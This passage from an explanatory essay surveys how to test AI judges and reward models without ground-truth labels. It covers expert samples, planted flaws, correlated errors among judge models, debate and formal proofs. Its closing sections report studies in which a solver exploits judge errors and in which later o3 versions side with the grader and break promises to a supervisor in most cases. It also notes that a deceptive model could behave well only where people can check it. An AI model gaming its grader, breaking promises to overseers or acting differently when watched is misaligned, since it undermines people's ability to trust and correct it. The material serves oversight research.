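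A series of successful tests can also be weaker evidence than it looks. In one of their examples, ten papers each suggest that a new model has no hidden goals, but all ten may rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, none of the ten is good evidence. The checker's successes at three levels could likewise all depend on a recognisable feature of flawed proofs that flawed research proofs lack. If errors multiply at each step, as in Kumar and colleagues' worst case, they can still look small at the last level anyone can measure.

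This argument is weaker for proofs than for the tasks Bowkis and colleagues mainly have in mind, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a model's honesty. Experts can disagree about that even when they have all the evidence, whereas a proof is either sound or not. But when reviewers can't follow a proof, their approval is only weak evidence that it is sound.

The best reply comes from Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Cases that people can't evaluate aren't always harder than those they can. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as difficult as AI safety research, but people have worked on it for longer and are better at evaluating the results. Developers could therefore train and test a judge in a domain that is as hard as the target but has ground truth, perhaps adding the difficulties that Canavan and colleagues built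 into their tests. They could use the same model they plan to deploy. The judge would then only have to generalize to a new subject of similar difficulty.

The evidence on whether training in one domain works in another is mixed. Training on conversations about cyberattacks produced good monitors for AI agents, but a trust function trained on chess was almost useless on multiple-choice questions. Radhakrishnan concedes that a model could probably tell the test domain from the real one, so a deceptive model could behave well only in the domain where people can check it.

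Radhakrishnan regards generalisation from poor labels and scalable oversight (helping people give better labels) as two approaches to one problem. Researchers should combine them and compare them in the same tests. For example, people could compare pairs of answers with the help of a model's criticisms, and a reward model could then be trained only on the comparisons they felt sure about.

Leike proposes adding more checks when nobody can label a judge's cases. For example, a judge's verdict on a proof should agree with its verdicts on the proof's parts, its answers to rephrased versions of the question, and what researchers can read from its internal state. Each extra check makes it harder for a model to lie consistently. The checks work better against lies than against honest misunderstandings, which can be naturally consistent.

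### A sample of expert labels

The most direct check is to buy correct labels for a random sample of target cases, even if each one takes a specialist weeks. If the judge's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors on *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. If the sample contains no errors, then with 95% confidence

error rate ≤ 3/*n*

If the check finds no errors in 300 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%. With 30 cases it is 10%. A single error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. This check can reveal kinds of error that nobody anticipated, if they are common enough to appear in the sample.

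The bound holds only for the kind of case sampled, so 300 doctoral-exam proofs provide no guarantee for research proofs. It also limits only the average error rate. If 1% of research proofs use some new technique, the judge could be wrong about all of them and still have an error rate of only 1%. A sample of 300 research proofs has a 5% chance of containing none that use the technique.

For a checker, the more dangerous error is usually accepting a flawed proof, and only the flawed proofs in the sample provide evidence about that. If a fifth of the 300 proofs are flawed and the judge rejects all 60, the bound on the share of flawed proofs it accepts is 5%, not 1%.

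The experts also have to be right, because if they miss the same flaw as the judge, the audit counts the shared mistake as a correct verdict. And if developers use one sample to choose among many versions of a judge, the winner may have scored well by luck. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike points out that this kind of check will eventually stop being possible, because there will be nobody more expert to hire.

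### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Expert labels can also train the judge. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how best to divide a fixed budget between correct labels and cheap ones. They priced a correct label at $1 and a small model's label at $0.10. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. The table gives the best result for each budget, averaged over three sets of language questions.

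| Budget | Accuracy | Cheap labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, the best mixture spent roughly half on cheap labels and half on correct ones. Cheap labels were worth buying only when the budget couldn't cover enough correct ones. Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a broad knowledge test, 256 correct labels were enough to bring out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model had learned, but they weren't reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter model. For a capable judge, a few hundred expert verdicts may therefore be a better purchase than thousands of doubtful ones.

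The small model had already trained on 8,000 correct labels for the same task, so its labels were probably better than a judge's would be outside its source domain. Mallen and Belrose also say that the best division could differ for a judge that must be right more than 99% of the time.

Labels that have trained a judge can't also test it, so developers have to set some aside. They have to choose the test cases at random, but for training it may help to label the cases the model is least sure about, which raised accuracy slightly at the $257 budget.

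### Planted flaws

People who can't label a proof may still be able to damage it. They don't need to know how good the original was, because the damaged version is most likely worse. A judge that gives both versions the same score has missed the damage.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* describes a test of twelve AI reviewers on copies of 30 recent astrophysics and machine-learning papers, into which models had inserted 357 errors. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations or general content, and ranged from subtle to blatant. The best reviewer on astrophysics found 71% of the errors, and the best on machine learning found 81%. Given the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. Two smaller models built for reviewing found less than 3%, although one had been trained on about 79,000 reviews of machine-learning papers.

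A reviewer that objects to everything would find every planted error, so the test also included undamaged copies. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10% on these. Measuring that rate requires deciding whether each objection to an undamaged copy is false, which the researchers did with other models and computer checks. In a domain without labels, the objection might be correct.

Planted errors also tend to be too easy. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first versions were so basic that the test no longer separated good reviewers from bad ones. To make subtle errors, the researchers had to delete text, such as a sentence explaining how a key measure was calculated. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) warns that contradictions written by a model may stand out because of their wording, though existing AI reviewers still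 did fairly badly on them. A high detection rate may therefore show only that the planted errors were easy to spot, although a low one is still a clear warning.

In an OpenAI example from Leike's talk, training a model on bugs that people had planted in code made it much better at finding such bugs. The researchers then gave the model's criticisms to people judging whether model-written programs worked. These people did better on average than those without the criticisms, but the difference could have been due to chance.

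Leike suggests training models to plant flaws that are as subtle and serious as possible. This should make the test harder, but someone still has to confirm that each change introduces a flaw. If nobody can follow a proof, a person who changes a sign or drops a condition won't know whether the argument still works. People also can't deliberately plant a kind of error they have never thought of.

### A second judge

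Comparing two judges requires no labels. When they give different verdicts on a proof, one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 10% of proofs, their error rates add up to at least 10%. Their agreement doesn't set an upper limit on their error rates, because both may be wrong about the same proof.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much two models' mistakes overlap as

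similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version of the measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident the models are.

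Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Judges also favoured models that resembled them. For example, one large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

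Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, turn such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. The results below are for 400 pairs of answers from which the judges had to choose the better one.

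| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The weaker models added more independent evidence, but a vote of all eleven was no more accurate than a vote of the best three.

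Other results support this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were about as informative as two independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one judge was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three other models was wrong in the same way on 82 of them. Some of the reference labels may be wrong, which would produce the same pattern.

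*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. They underrate more accurate models. A judge assessing work beyond its ability may therefore reject correct proofs as well as accept flawed ones.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to measure how much the judges' errors overlap. That set should come from the target domain, since the overlap can vary between kinds of cases. For the three Gemini models, the correlation was 0.42 on these pairs and 0.32 on pairs about harmlessness.

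### Fresh labels from debate

In a debate, one model defends an answer, another can attack it, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. The verdicts can serve as labels for testing or training another judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. One copy of a model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. For comparison, the judge also decided cases after hearing only the proposer.

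Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings. The judges' scores, which average how well they identify right and wrong solutions, rose by 7 to 16 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected about as many correct solutions as before. A single criticism worked as well as a longer exchange.

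In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. For one of these judges, the share of correct verdicts reached by checking the solution itself fell from 67–82% to 16–31% when a critic was added.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues didn't test tasks without checkable answers. Their two conditions are still useful for planning an audit. Developers can read the transcripts to see whether a judge checks the criticisms, but they need ground truth to find out whether the critic is better than the judge. For proofs, the best outcome is a criticism of one step that an expert can confirm.

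### Formal proofs

Proof assistants avoid these problems because they check every proof by the same mechanical rules. The label on a thousand-page formal proof is as reliable as the label on a one-line exercise, even if no mathematician understands the proof. For mathematics, this comes close to what Radhakrishnan recommends, which is a domain that is equally hard but has ground truth.

A correct formal proof shows that the formal statement is true, but a prose proof of the same theorem may still contain a gap, so the formal proof's label may be wrong for the prose proof. To test a checker of prose proofs, someone has to translate the prose into a formal proof step by step, and a failed translation may be the translator's fault rather than a flaw in the prose. Parts of mathematics that are easy to formalise may also differ from the rest. And many judges assess things that nobody knows how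 to state formally, such as whether an AI agent acted in its user's interest.

### Using the judge as a reward

All these checks assume that the judge only scores existing work. If its scores also train another model, even a low error rate can do a lot of damage. Suppose a solver writes a sound proof of a hard theorem once in a thousand attempts, and the judge accepts every sound proof and only 1% of flawed ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts 100 sound proofs and 999 flawed ones, so 91% of the rewards go to flawed proofs.

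Training then makes proofs like these more common. If the judge accepts them because they share some feature, such as a confident appeal to a theorem that doesn't apply, the solver will use it more often and the judge's error rate will rise above 1%. An audit from before training can't reveal this because the solver's proofs have since changed, so developers would have to keep sampling its latest work. When Leike wrote his essay, he and his colleagues had not yet studied how well a judge trained by weak-to-strong generalisation stays accurate when a solver is trained against it.

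A model may also learn to pursue the judge's approval in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader, the program that scores answers during training, rewards one coding style while users or the developer prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. Comparing the code that the two copies then wrote showed whose preference they followed.

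Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the developer, the model's choices changed much less over training. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please users, the developer or the grader. On a set of short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't complete its task without the tool.

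| Share of promises broken | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version often made its choice explicit in its reasoning. These results come from coding tasks and a single training run, and the honesty test compared only two versions.

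A solver that aims for the judge's approval behaves like one that aims for correct proofs wherever the judge is right, so good scores can't be used to distinguish them. They differ where the judge is wrong, and without labels nobody knows where that is. Højmark and colleagues' method needs no correct labels for the solver's work, so it offers a partial check. Developers could apply it to a solver trained on their judge's scores, to see whether the solver's behaviour depends on what it believes the judge rewards.
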